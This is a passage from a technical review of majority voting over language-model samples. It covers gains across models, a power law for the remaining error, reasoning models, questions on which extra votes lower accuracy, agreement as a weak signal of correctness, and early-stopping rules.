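*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to newer models and to programming. In the basic version, its "agents" are separate calls to one model, with no communication between them. For questions with a fixed answer, the method takes an ordinary vote and uses no special reasoning prompt. Programs rarely match exactly, so the method scores each one by its total similarity to the other samples and returns the highest scorer. It measures similarity with BLEU, a metric from machine translation that counts shared word sequences. The results below compare a single answer with a vote over 40 samples, averaged over ten runs.

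| Test | Llama2-13B | Llama2-70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35% → 59% | 54% → 74% | 73% → 85% | 88% |
| MATH (contest problems) | 3% → 9% | 5% → 11% | 29% → 39% | 40% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42% → 51% | 55% → 60% | 59% → 70% | 77% |
| Chess (tracking the pieces) | 14% → 18% | 12% → 13% | 51% → 55% | 65% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14% → 18% | 24% → 33% | 67% → 73% | 88% |

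On GSM8K, a majority vote over 15 answers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama2 was about as accurate as one answer from the 70-billion version. The vote takes 2.8 times as much computation, assuming that computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters and that the answers are equally long. Voting with the smaller model therefore makes sense mainly for someone whose hardware can't hold the larger one. Whether the smaller model can match the larger one also depends on the task. On MMLU and HumanEval, even a vote over 40 answers from the smaller model was less accurate than a single answer from the larger one.

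Li and colleagues conclude that voting helps more on harder tasks and with weaker models, but this depends on their measuring the gain relative to the original accuracy. By that measure, Llama2-13B improved by 200% on MATH and only 69% on GSM8K. In percentage points, it gained 6 on MATH and 24 on GSM8K, and voting removed 6% of its errors on MATH and 37% on GSM8K. For someone who wants a reliable system, the remaining errors matter more than the relative improvement, so voting was much less useful on MATH, the harder test.

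They also built an artificial task in which they could vary one kind of difficulty at a time. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to multiply $S$ pairs of whole numbers between $-I$ and $I$, add up the products, and choose which of $K$ equally likely ranges contained the total. As $I$ grew from 10 to 400, the gain from 40 votes rose, peaked at 100 and 200, and then fell. The margin would lead us to expect this, because a single answer is usually already right when the numbers are small, and the right range is probably no longer the most common answer when they are very large.

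The gain increased throughout as the number of products rose from one to eight. It ranged from 4% to 18% in the easiest setting and from 16% to 48% in a harder one. Each extra product gives the model another chance to make an error, but a vote can still recover the correct total as long as different samples make errors in different places.

### Why the curves flatten

Average accuracy levels off because extra votes change the outcome on only a few questions. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), which describes a pipeline that sends each question to a procedure suited to its type, reports 16 runs on roughly a thousand questions. All 16 outputs agreed on 457 questions, and further votes on those would almost never change the answer. The leading answer was at most two votes ahead on 90 questions. Drawing 16 more samples on each of the 201 questions with a lead of six or less changed 33 answers, 29 of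 them on questions where the lead had been two or less. The 33 changes took over 3,200 extra samples and were not necessarily all improvements.

Hard questions account for the rest of the flattening. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem nine times, and a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one 28.4% of the time with the first model and 27.2% with the second. Some of these were close votes that more samples could still reverse, and the rest were hard questions.

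*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar separation in a formula. It treats the share of samples that give a certain answer as an estimate of whether that answer is right. If the model gives the answer with probability $p$, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected squared error after $n$ samples is

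$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p-c)^2$$

For a wrong answer with $p = 0.6$, the first term falls from 0.24 with one sample to 0.006 with forty, while the second term stays at 0.36. The formula describes the error of the vote share rather than of the winning answer, but in both cases taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's answer probabilities without changing them.

### A power law for the remaining error

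Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, worked out how quickly accuracy approaches its limit. They begin with one question whose modal answer is correct. If that answer has probability $p_1$ and its closest rival $p_2$, the probability that a vote over $x$ samples goes wrong is at most about

$$e^{-mx}, \qquad m = \left(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}\right)^2$$

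with a correction to the rate that fades as $x$ grows. Feng and colleagues call $m$ the margin, but it differs from the margin $D = p_1 - p_2$ used so far. When two close rivals share all the probability, $m$ is nearly $D^2/2$, the same rate as in Hoeffding's bound. It is larger when other answers take some of the probability. At 55% against 45%, for example, $D$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 0.005. At 20% against 10%, $D$ is still 0.1 but $m$ is 0.017, so the same level of certainty takes less than a third as many votes.

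The error on a whole set of questions is the average of these exponentials. If $f(m)$ is the density of questions at each value of $m$, the average is

$$\mathrm{err}(x) = \int_0^1 e^{-mx} f(m)\,dm$$

After $x$ votes, questions with $m$ well above $1/x$ are practically settled, and the remaining error comes from those below it. Suppose margins are evenly distributed near zero, so that a margin between 0 and 0.01 is as common as one between 0.01 and 0.02. The share of questions with a margin below some small value is proportional to that value. Since $m$ grows with the square of the margin, the share with $m$ below $1/x$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{x}$. The error therefore falls as $x^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes four times as many votes. The average error falls much more slowly than the exponential rate at which each question settles, because some questions with smaller margins always remain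 unsettled.

The derivation assumes infinitely many questions, all with correct modal answers and some with margins arbitrarily close to zero. It also treats the upper bound as the actual error. If small margins are rarer than the derivation assumes, the error falls faster. Feng and colleagues construct sets of questions for which it falls as $x^{-n-1/2}$, for any positive $n$. A real test has finitely many questions, so unless one has an exact tie, the smallest margin is above zero and the error must eventually fall exponentially.

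To check the theory, Feng and colleagues drew 100 samples per question from small Llama and Qwen models and simulated votes from those samples. The predicted and measured rates for single questions correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 across four combinations of model and test. On questions with correct modal answers, the average error closely followed a power law. On complete sets of free-response questions, which include hard ones, the error approached a limit above zero, and the power law described how it did so. On multiple-choice sets, accuracy often rose and fell, which they attribute to wrong answers concentrating on a few options. The power law depends on questions with very narrow margins, and 100 samples can't reliably identify the modal answers to those questions, which weakens the check.

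*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports the accuracy of plain voting at budgets of 250,000, 1 million and 5 million tokens, which allows a rough test of whether accuracy approaches its limit as $x^{-1/2}$. If it does, and the number of votes is proportional to the budget, the accuracies at the two smaller budgets determine the accuracy at the largest.

| Test | 250,000 tokens | 1 million | 5 million | Predicted at 5 million |
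|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 41.3% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 66.9% | 69.1% | 69.9% | 70.3% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 13.7% | 14.1% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.8% | 53.5% | 56.9% | 55.0% |

The prediction is within half a point on three of the tests and almost two points too low on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Three budgets are too few to establish a power law. Using twenty times as many tokens raised scores by 0.5 to 6.1 points.

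### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought, in which the model often checks its work and tries another approach. Voting can still improve the accuracy of such models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open-weight example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They report that training raised its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that a vote over 16 samples raised accuracy further to 86.7%.

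The company's longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives similar figures for the finished model R1, whose score rose from 79.8% to 86.7% with voting. The AIME 2024 set has only 30 problems, so 86.7% means 26 correct answers. R1's coverage over 64 samples was 90.0%, or 27 problems, so voting came within one problem of the best possible result from choosing among such samples.

The gap between vote accuracy and coverage is wider on more recent contests. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 contests. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases. The models' most common answers were mostly settled after 16 samples. Ma and Zhang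 drew eight more and replaced the winner if at least five of the new samples agreed on a different answer. This rarely changed a result, and it never did when they required seven or eight to agree.

The next table lists results with both single-answer and voted accuracy. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, come from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025). The Gemini result comes from *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025).

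| Model and test | Votes | One answer | Voted | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 64 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 | 5% |
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| Route-Verify-Vote pipeline, mixed questions | 16 | 70.7% | 74.6% | 3.9 | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO 2025 | 512 | 75.6% | 86.7% | 11.1 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 16 | 77.9% | 86.7% | 8.8 | 40% |
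| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 15 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 1.6 | 80% |

Loo argues that voting has become wasteful as models have improved. The gain in percentage points does shrink near the top of the scale, because a model at 98% has only two points left to gain. But voting removed about as large a share of errors for R1-Zero and GPT-OSS-120B as for PaLM in 2022, and the largest share for Gemini, although Gemini's figure depends on a handful of problems. These rows mix different tests, numbers of votes and ways of measuring a single answer, so they can't establish a trend. They do count against the idea that better models make only errors that voting can't fix. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and it is still unknown whether the pattern holds for those.

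Training can also shrink the gain from voting without making the vote any worse. Suppose the correct answer to a question already leads with 60% of samples, and training raises this to 90%. A large vote is right both before and after, so its gain over a single sample falls from 40 points to 10. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Costello and colleagues in which voting added less as repeated training on a model's own answers improved its single-sample accuracy. This is thin evidence for a general rule, and R1-Zero still gained 8.8 points from voting after long reinforcement training.

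Voting can no longer raise scores much on several of the older tests. One GPT-3 version reached 100% on MultiArith with voting in 2022, and R1 scores 97.3% with a single answer on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Loo found that 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. The same model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes the drop to noise from the extra samples, but Loo used a second model to pick the consensus answer, and that model's mistakes could also have caused the drop.

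Coverage is also approaching 100% on newer contests. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares three base models, which have not yet had the usual training to follow instructions. Their coverage over 32 samples on AIME 2026 ranged from 90.0% to 96.7%. Even base models now fail to solve only a few problems in that contest when given many samples, although a single sample or a vote may be much less accurate.

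### More votes or one longer chain

The tokens used for a vote could go towards a single longer chain of reasoning instead. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them with one answer per problem, using an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, which doesn't produce long reasoning, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o answers take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, yet voting over them barely improved the score. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o scored 13.4% with 64 votes, compared with 79.8% for one answer from R1.

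DeepSeek's explanation is that separate samples can't build on one another. In a long chain of reasoning, the model can notice an error, go back and try another method. This can turn a hard question into an easy one by making the model more likely to reach the right answer. Adding more votes doesn't change how likely each sample is to be right.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of length, however, because R1 and GPT-4o were trained differently. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its long reasoning, scores 39.2% on AIME 2024 with one answer, three times GPT-4o's score after 64 votes. It would be fairer to compare R1 with majority votes over V3's answers. A controlled test would give one model the same total number of tokens, once as a single long chain and once as many shorter ones, and the DeepSeek figures can't substitute for that test.

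The two methods also work together, since voting further improved R1's score on AIME 2024. Long chains sometimes get stuck on a wrong approach, and a fresh sample may avoid it. R1 adjusted the length of its chains to the problem, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the most difficult, while a fixed number of votes multiplies the tokens used on every problem by the same factor, including those the model would have solved at the first attempt. Voting is faster, however, because the samples can run in parallel, whereas a model has to write a longer chain one token at a time.

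## Questions on which more votes lower accuracy

On a hard question, extra votes make the final answer more likely to be wrong. Average scores tend to hide this because gains on easy questions offset the losses. Seeing the losses requires drawing many samples per question and measuring accuracy on each question separately.

### A curve that rises and then falls

In 2024, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment to accompany their theory of easy and hard questions. They gave GPT-3.5 four multiple-choice tests, covering high-school physics, truthfulness, graduate-level science, and the fact-checking of 500 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On the physics questions and on AVeriTeC, accuracy rose and then fell as they added votes, up to 1,000 per claim on AVeriTeC. When they separated the questions by difficulty, accuracy kept rising on the easy ones, where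 the correct answer was the most likely one, and kept falling on the hard ones, where it was not.

GPT-3.5 judged one AVeriTeC claim correctly in 67% of samples, so a large vote gets it right. On another claim, 34% of samples gave the correct verdict, but 56% gave the same wrong one, so a vote over 21 samples is right only about 14% of the time, and a vote over 101 less than 1%.

### The count on GPQA Diamond

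In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted the questions in GPQA Diamond on which voting lowers accuracy. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Bahuguna sampled Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B 64 times per question at a temperature of 0.7. He used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses, which he registered with pass marks before analysing the other 151. The main prediction was that a vote over 64 samples would be less accurate than a single sample on at least a third of the 151 questions. The vote was less accurate on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

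Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 questions for Qwen (95% interval 49.5% to 63.6%) and 65.7% for Llama (59.1% to 71.7%). Average accuracy across all the questions still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both results can be true because the harmed questions had little accuracy to lose. If a vote over all 64 samples is wrong, accuracy on that question drops from the single-sample level to zero, and if it is right, accuracy rises to 100%. Bahuguna reports that an ideal rule, which uses either one sample or 64 depending on which is better for each question, reaches 46.2% accuracy for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. This rule beats plain voting only on the harmed questions, so its lead gives the single-sample accuracy on those questions, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

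| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 57% | 66% |
| Accuracy of one sample on these | 16% | 15% |
| Questions on which the vote is right | 37% | 31% |
| Accuracy of one sample on these | 67% | 56% |
| Change in average accuracy from voting | +2.7 points | +4.0 points |

For Qwen, 57% of the questions lose 16 points each, which lowers overall accuracy by 9.3 points. The 37% on which the vote is right gain 33 points each, which raises it by 12.0. Qwen never gave a correct answer to most of the remaining questions, so voting could not lower its accuracy on those.

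This makes the 56.6% less surprising. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and on nearly all of those at least one of the 64 samples was right. Any model that usually fails a test but sometimes guesses correctly will show a similar figure. On this test, voting on every question is still slightly more accurate than never voting, but the advantage is fragile. Qwen scored 31.8% on the 151 confirmatory questions with or without voting, so its whole average gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, which happened to be easier.

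The ideal rule is also less useful than its score suggests. Even if someone knew exactly which questions were hard, switching from a vote to one sample on those questions would only lower the error rate on them from 100% to 84%.

The study has a single author and covers one test and two small models that do not use long reasoning. Llama's 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but could not afford to on commercial services that charge by the token. One model was unavailable, one finished only 65% of its answers within 16,384 tokens, and one produced no answers within 4,096.

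The paper's third version lists 24 corrections and disclosures. The confirmatory set had mistakenly included three of the exploratory questions, and Bahuguna's rerun did not reproduce a claimed advantage for a method of estimating the best number of votes. These checks have not overturned the counts of harmed questions. For example, breaking ties at random instead of alphabetically gives between 109 and 113 harmed questions for Qwen, compared with the published 112.

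### Models of about one billion parameters

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a vote over five samples with one greedy answer, which is what most users would otherwise get. They tested two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, on 200 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. They ran each model both at 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits per weight. In the table, "fixed" is the share of problems on which the greedy answer was wrong and the vote was right, and "broken" is the reverse.

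| Model | Test | Greedy | Vote over 5 | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
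| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting gave a net gain in seven of the eight rows. For Qwen at 16 bits on GSM8K, though, it changed 45 of the 200 results for a net gain of only three correct answers.

Yang and colleagues then considered an oracle that votes only when the vote would fix a wrong greedy answer. Its accuracy equals the greedy accuracy plus the "fixed" share, or equivalently the vote's accuracy plus the "broken" share. For 4-bit Qwen on MATH-500, the oracle's accuracy is 16.5%, compared with 9.5% for always voting. Across all the tests, the oracle used 23% to 30% of the computation of always voting. It beats always voting by definition whenever voting breaks an answer, so the useful finding is the size of the gap, 3 to 10.5 points. The oracle needs to know the correct answers, so Yang and colleagues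 also built a practical version that uses the model's confidence in its greedy answer. This version removed 36% to 79% of the computation, but it kept only about 98% to 99% of the vote's accuracy, with wide uncertainty, and did not recover the broken answers.

Many of these losses probably have a different cause from those on GPQA. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of them, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost. With so few votes, a correct answer can lose by chance even if it is the model's most likely answer, and more samples would then correct the result. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious remedy, but they drew only five per problem, which is too few to distinguish bad luck from a hard question.

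Qwen did worse with compression. The average number of different answers among five samples rose from 3.8 to 4.2, and the winning answer's average share of the votes fell from 42% to 35%. Each combination ran only once, so these results at most suggest a link between compression and harm.

### Larger models

A large vote can lower accuracy only on questions where the most common answer is wrong. The share of harmed questions therefore can't exceed the vote's error rate, and it shrinks as models improve. It can be calculated by subtracting the vote's accuracy from coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample. This gives the share of questions where some sample is right but the vote is wrong, and on those questions a random pick from the same samples would have done better on average.

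Based on the figures given earlier, voting lowered accuracy on 9.3% of the contest problems for the three reasoning models that Ma and Zhang tested, and on one of the 30 AIME 2024 problems for DeepSeek-R1. The vote on some of these problems may have been close enough that more samples would reverse it.

Some evidence also comes from the GPT-4.1 family, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, released 265,000 samples from the nano, mini and full versions on GPQA Diamond and AIME problems, drawn in batches of 50 by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, sorted the questions into five groups by difficulty. On 37 GPQA questions that nano got right about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 points. On the hardest group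 for mini, it lowered accuracy by 5 points, from about 5% per sample to about zero. Over all questions, voting raised average accuracy for every combination of model, test and prompt, by between half a point and seven points. The same paper tested open-weight models of up to 122 billion parameters, and voting raised the largest one's accuracy on AIME problems from 22.2% to 26.6%.

The detailed counts of harmed questions therefore come from small models, and none of these studies measured this harm in the strongest models of late 2026. Those models must still have some harmed questions, unless every question they get wrong with voting is one that no sample answers correctly. The share of harmed questions is unknown, but it must be under 10% on tests where the models score above 90% with voting.

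### Agreement as a warning sign

Agreement among samples shows the size of the margin but not its sign. If 80% of the samples give the same answer, the margin is large, but it is positive only if that answer is right. A user therefore can't rely on disagreement to identify the hard questions and send them to a person or a different system.

Bahuguna grouped the GPQA questions by the share of the 64 samples that backed the winner.

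| Share of samples behind the winner | Qwen2.5-7B: winner correct | Llama-3-8B: winner correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Qwen's answers were more likely to be correct when agreement was high, though answers with at least three quarters of the votes were still wrong almost half the time. Llama showed no measurable relation between agreement and accuracy. The 28.6% figure is 10 out of 35 questions, too small a sample to show that high agreement is worse than low agreement.

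Bahuguna also tested a rule that stops after eight samples if at least 75% of them agree and otherwise votes over 64. For Qwen, it scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always using 64, and needed 40 samples on average. Accuracy was unlikely to change much, because an answer with that large a lead after eight samples will usually still lead after 64. Ding found that a rule that stopped once the samples agreed used 60% fewer samples with no more errors. Agreement is a good reason to stop sampling, but the agreed answer may still be wrong.

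The probability a model gives its answer letter is no better for choosing among samples on the same question. Qwen samples that disagreed with the plurality still gave their own letter typical odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. The reasoning has apparently settled the choice before the model writes the letter, as the work on forks in reasoning would suggest.

Ding's data show how often samples from larger models agree on a wrong answer. The table counts batches of 50 samples in which at least 80% had the same answer.

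| Model on GPQA Diamond | Batches with at least 80% agreement | Share of those with a wrong winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% to 67% | 36% to 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

Samples from the full GPT-4.1 agreed most often, but the model was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, so their agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was correct. The third row, the only one with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, has the lowest error rate. Without written reasoning, samples may agree simply because they have little opportunity to differ.

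Some of the agreement reflected the options' letters rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the answer options, mini's majority picked the same content every time on only 35% of 48 questions, and the full model's majority did so on 56%. Both models chose the last option less often than chance, whatever it contained. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, agreement predicted correctness better for every model, probably because wrong answers can be spread over more values.

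Ding also ran a small check on newer models, taking ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong for some questions, so these error rates may be too high. On one such question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models tested chose the same option, which differed from the key.

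Agreement is more informative on easier tests. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put questions from finance exams and company reports to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 91% correctly. They changed each question instead of repeating it, for example by paraphrasing it or reordering the options, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and the others 33.7%, which is about eight times the odds of error. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would usefully reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the errors would remain, because nine in ten answers were highly consistent.

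The value of high agreement therefore depends on how many confidently wrong answers a model gives on the test in question, which can be measured only with known answers. This value may not increase with model size. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined trivia and science questions on which a model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. In Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors were ones that voting could not correct. In the mathematics results above, by contrast, voting removed about as large a share of errors for recent models as for PaLM. A likely reason for the difference is that a fact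 takes one step to recall, while a long calculation can go wrong in many places.

### Why wrong samples agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether 50 samples that agree on a wrong answer are independent. For each question, they used other batches of samples to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then drew independent votes with those probabilities and compared the agreement in simulated wrong votes with the agreement in real ones.

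For five open-weight models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulated agreement was 100% to 106% of the real agreement. The mathematics of repeated sampling assumes independent draws, and independent draws from a distribution that favours a wrong answer are enough to explain the real agreement.

For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced only 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The most plausible explanation is that Ding's participants each wrote their own prompts, so an estimate from one person's batch may not fit another's. The open-weight models received the same prompt every time. When the simulation let the preferred wrong answers vary from batch to batch, it produced more agreement on AIME than the real data contain. This suggests that such variation would be enough to explain the missing agreement, though the study can't separate the effect of the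 prompts from differences between the models.

For GPT-4.1 mini, the winning answer also differed between two batches of 50 samples on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME problems. Chance in close votes explains some of these changes, but on GPQA the winner changed 17% of the time even when at least 98% of the first batch had agreed. The most common answer depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a near-unanimous vote can reflect the wording of one particular prompt.

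### Faults in a shared prompt

A fault in the prompt affects every sample. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with six open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems. They inserted random punctuation into the questions or replaced words with misspellings, some taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and then took a vote over up to 25 sampled answers to each altered question.

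Averaged over all models, tests and conditions, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one sample to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. Light punctuation noise did little damage once there were five votes, but the Wikipedia misspellings lowered accuracy by about 8 points however many votes there were. Even with 25 votes, the misspellings typically turned more than one in ten correct answers into wrong ones.

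One of the damaged questions shows how this can happen. In the original, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. In the misspelled version, the part about baking ended in "every days Width four". The model took the four to be the number of muffins, ignored it as irrelevant, and calculated, with correct arithmetic, that she would sell 13 eggs for $26. Other samples may well misread the text in the same way, and if most do, the majority answer will be $26.

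The punctuation mostly made the correct answer less likely but still the most likely one, and voting can repair that. On some problems, however, the damaged text has a different most likely answer, and more votes cannot correct this because every sample is a response to the same text. This explains the persistent gap more exactly than the loss of independence to which Alavi and colleagues attribute it, since the samples remain independent of one another.

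Engineers address this by duplicating the input too, which here means wording the question differently for each sample. That could help where the wording determines which answer wins the vote, as it often did for GPT-4.1 mini. It can't restore information that the original text has lost or correct errors that persist when the question is reworded. In the finance tests of Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, nearly half of all wrong answers stayed the same in every version of the question.

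## Other ways of choosing an answer from the same samples

When a vote returns a wrong answer, the right one is often among the samples. This was true for 43% of the wrong votes on Ma and Zhang's contest problems. A better way of choosing could therefore raise accuracy without a better model. Coverage is the upper limit on accuracy for any method that returns one of the samples.

### Coverage and voted accuracy

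In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They also chose answers by a vote, by a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

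Newer models solve most MATH problems at the first attempt, so these figures are now history, but the reason for the gap still applies. If each sample is right with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ samples is right with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 63% with 100 samples and 99.3% with 500. But only about five of the 500 samples will be correct, while a wrong answer with a probability of 30% will get about 150 votes. Drawing more samples increases both counts in proportion, so majority voting will still not choose the correct answer. A checker that tests each sample separately needs only one correct sample, however many wrong ones agree with each other.

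Coverage can also include lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that answered 0.27% of MATH problems correctly with one sample, reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Many of those answers are short numbers, so the model probably reached some of them without sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of thought from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that ended in the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found valid reasoning in 96. This suggests that lucky guesses are uncommon for that model on easy problems, but it is weaker evidence about Pythia on harder ones.

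Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated how accurate a vote would be with unlimited samples. They drew at least 80 per problem from each of 11 open-weight models, took the most common answer as the modal answer, and counted how often it was right. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, this limit was 90.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 74.4% for a single sample. The model's coverage over 85 samples was 96.7%. Four of the 30 problems illustrate the difference:

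| Problem | Correct samples out of 85 | Right answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 17 | 204 | 204 |
| 14 | 3 | 60 | 74 |
| 15 | 0 | 735 | 147 |
| 30 | 14 | 240 | 188 |

On problem 13, the right answer wins the vote with 20% of the samples because the wrong samples are spread across different answers. On problems 14 and 30, voting misses the right answer, though a perfect checker would find it. On problem 15, neither method can succeed. The estimate is least certain for problems like 13, where 85 samples may not be enough to identify the most common answer.

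### Stopping once the leader is safe

Some methods keep the vote but make it cheaper. Adaptive-Consistency, a rule from 2023, checks after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the rule looks only at the two most common answers, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes. It treats every split of probability between them as equally likely beforehand, and computes the probability that the runner-up is really the more likely answer:

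$$P(p_1 < p_2) = \int_0^{1/2} \mathrm{Beta}(x;\, n_1+1,\, n_2+1)\,dx$$

Sampling stops when this falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the rule stops after four samples if all agree, and otherwise when the vote reaches six to one, eight to two, and so on.

Komiyama and colleagues use a similar rule that also allows for answers not yet seen. From the vote counts, with a small extra weight for an unseen answer, they draw 1,000 random sets of answer probabilities and record the share $P$ in which the current leader is the most likely answer. If the samples so far contain $s$ different answers, sampling stops when

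$$s\,\frac{P}{1-P}$$

reaches a chosen level. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three samples per problem was as accurate as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten was as accurate as a fixed hundred. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the problems on which the rule stops early tend to have short answers anyway.

The 5% in the first rule is an average over all possible splits, and the error rate is higher when the split is close. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%. The rule stops on the less likely answer after four samples, when all four give that answer, 4.1% of the time. It stops on that answer after seven samples, with a six-to-one lead, another 1.8% of the time. The rule therefore picks the less likely answer within seven samples 5.9% of the time, and later stops add to this.

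### What a stopping guarantee covers

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for certifying that an answer the user names in advance is the model's single most likely one. If it is not, the probability that the rule ever certifies it is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This limit holds for every question, however close the model's top answers are in probability, and even if the user looks at the count after every sample.

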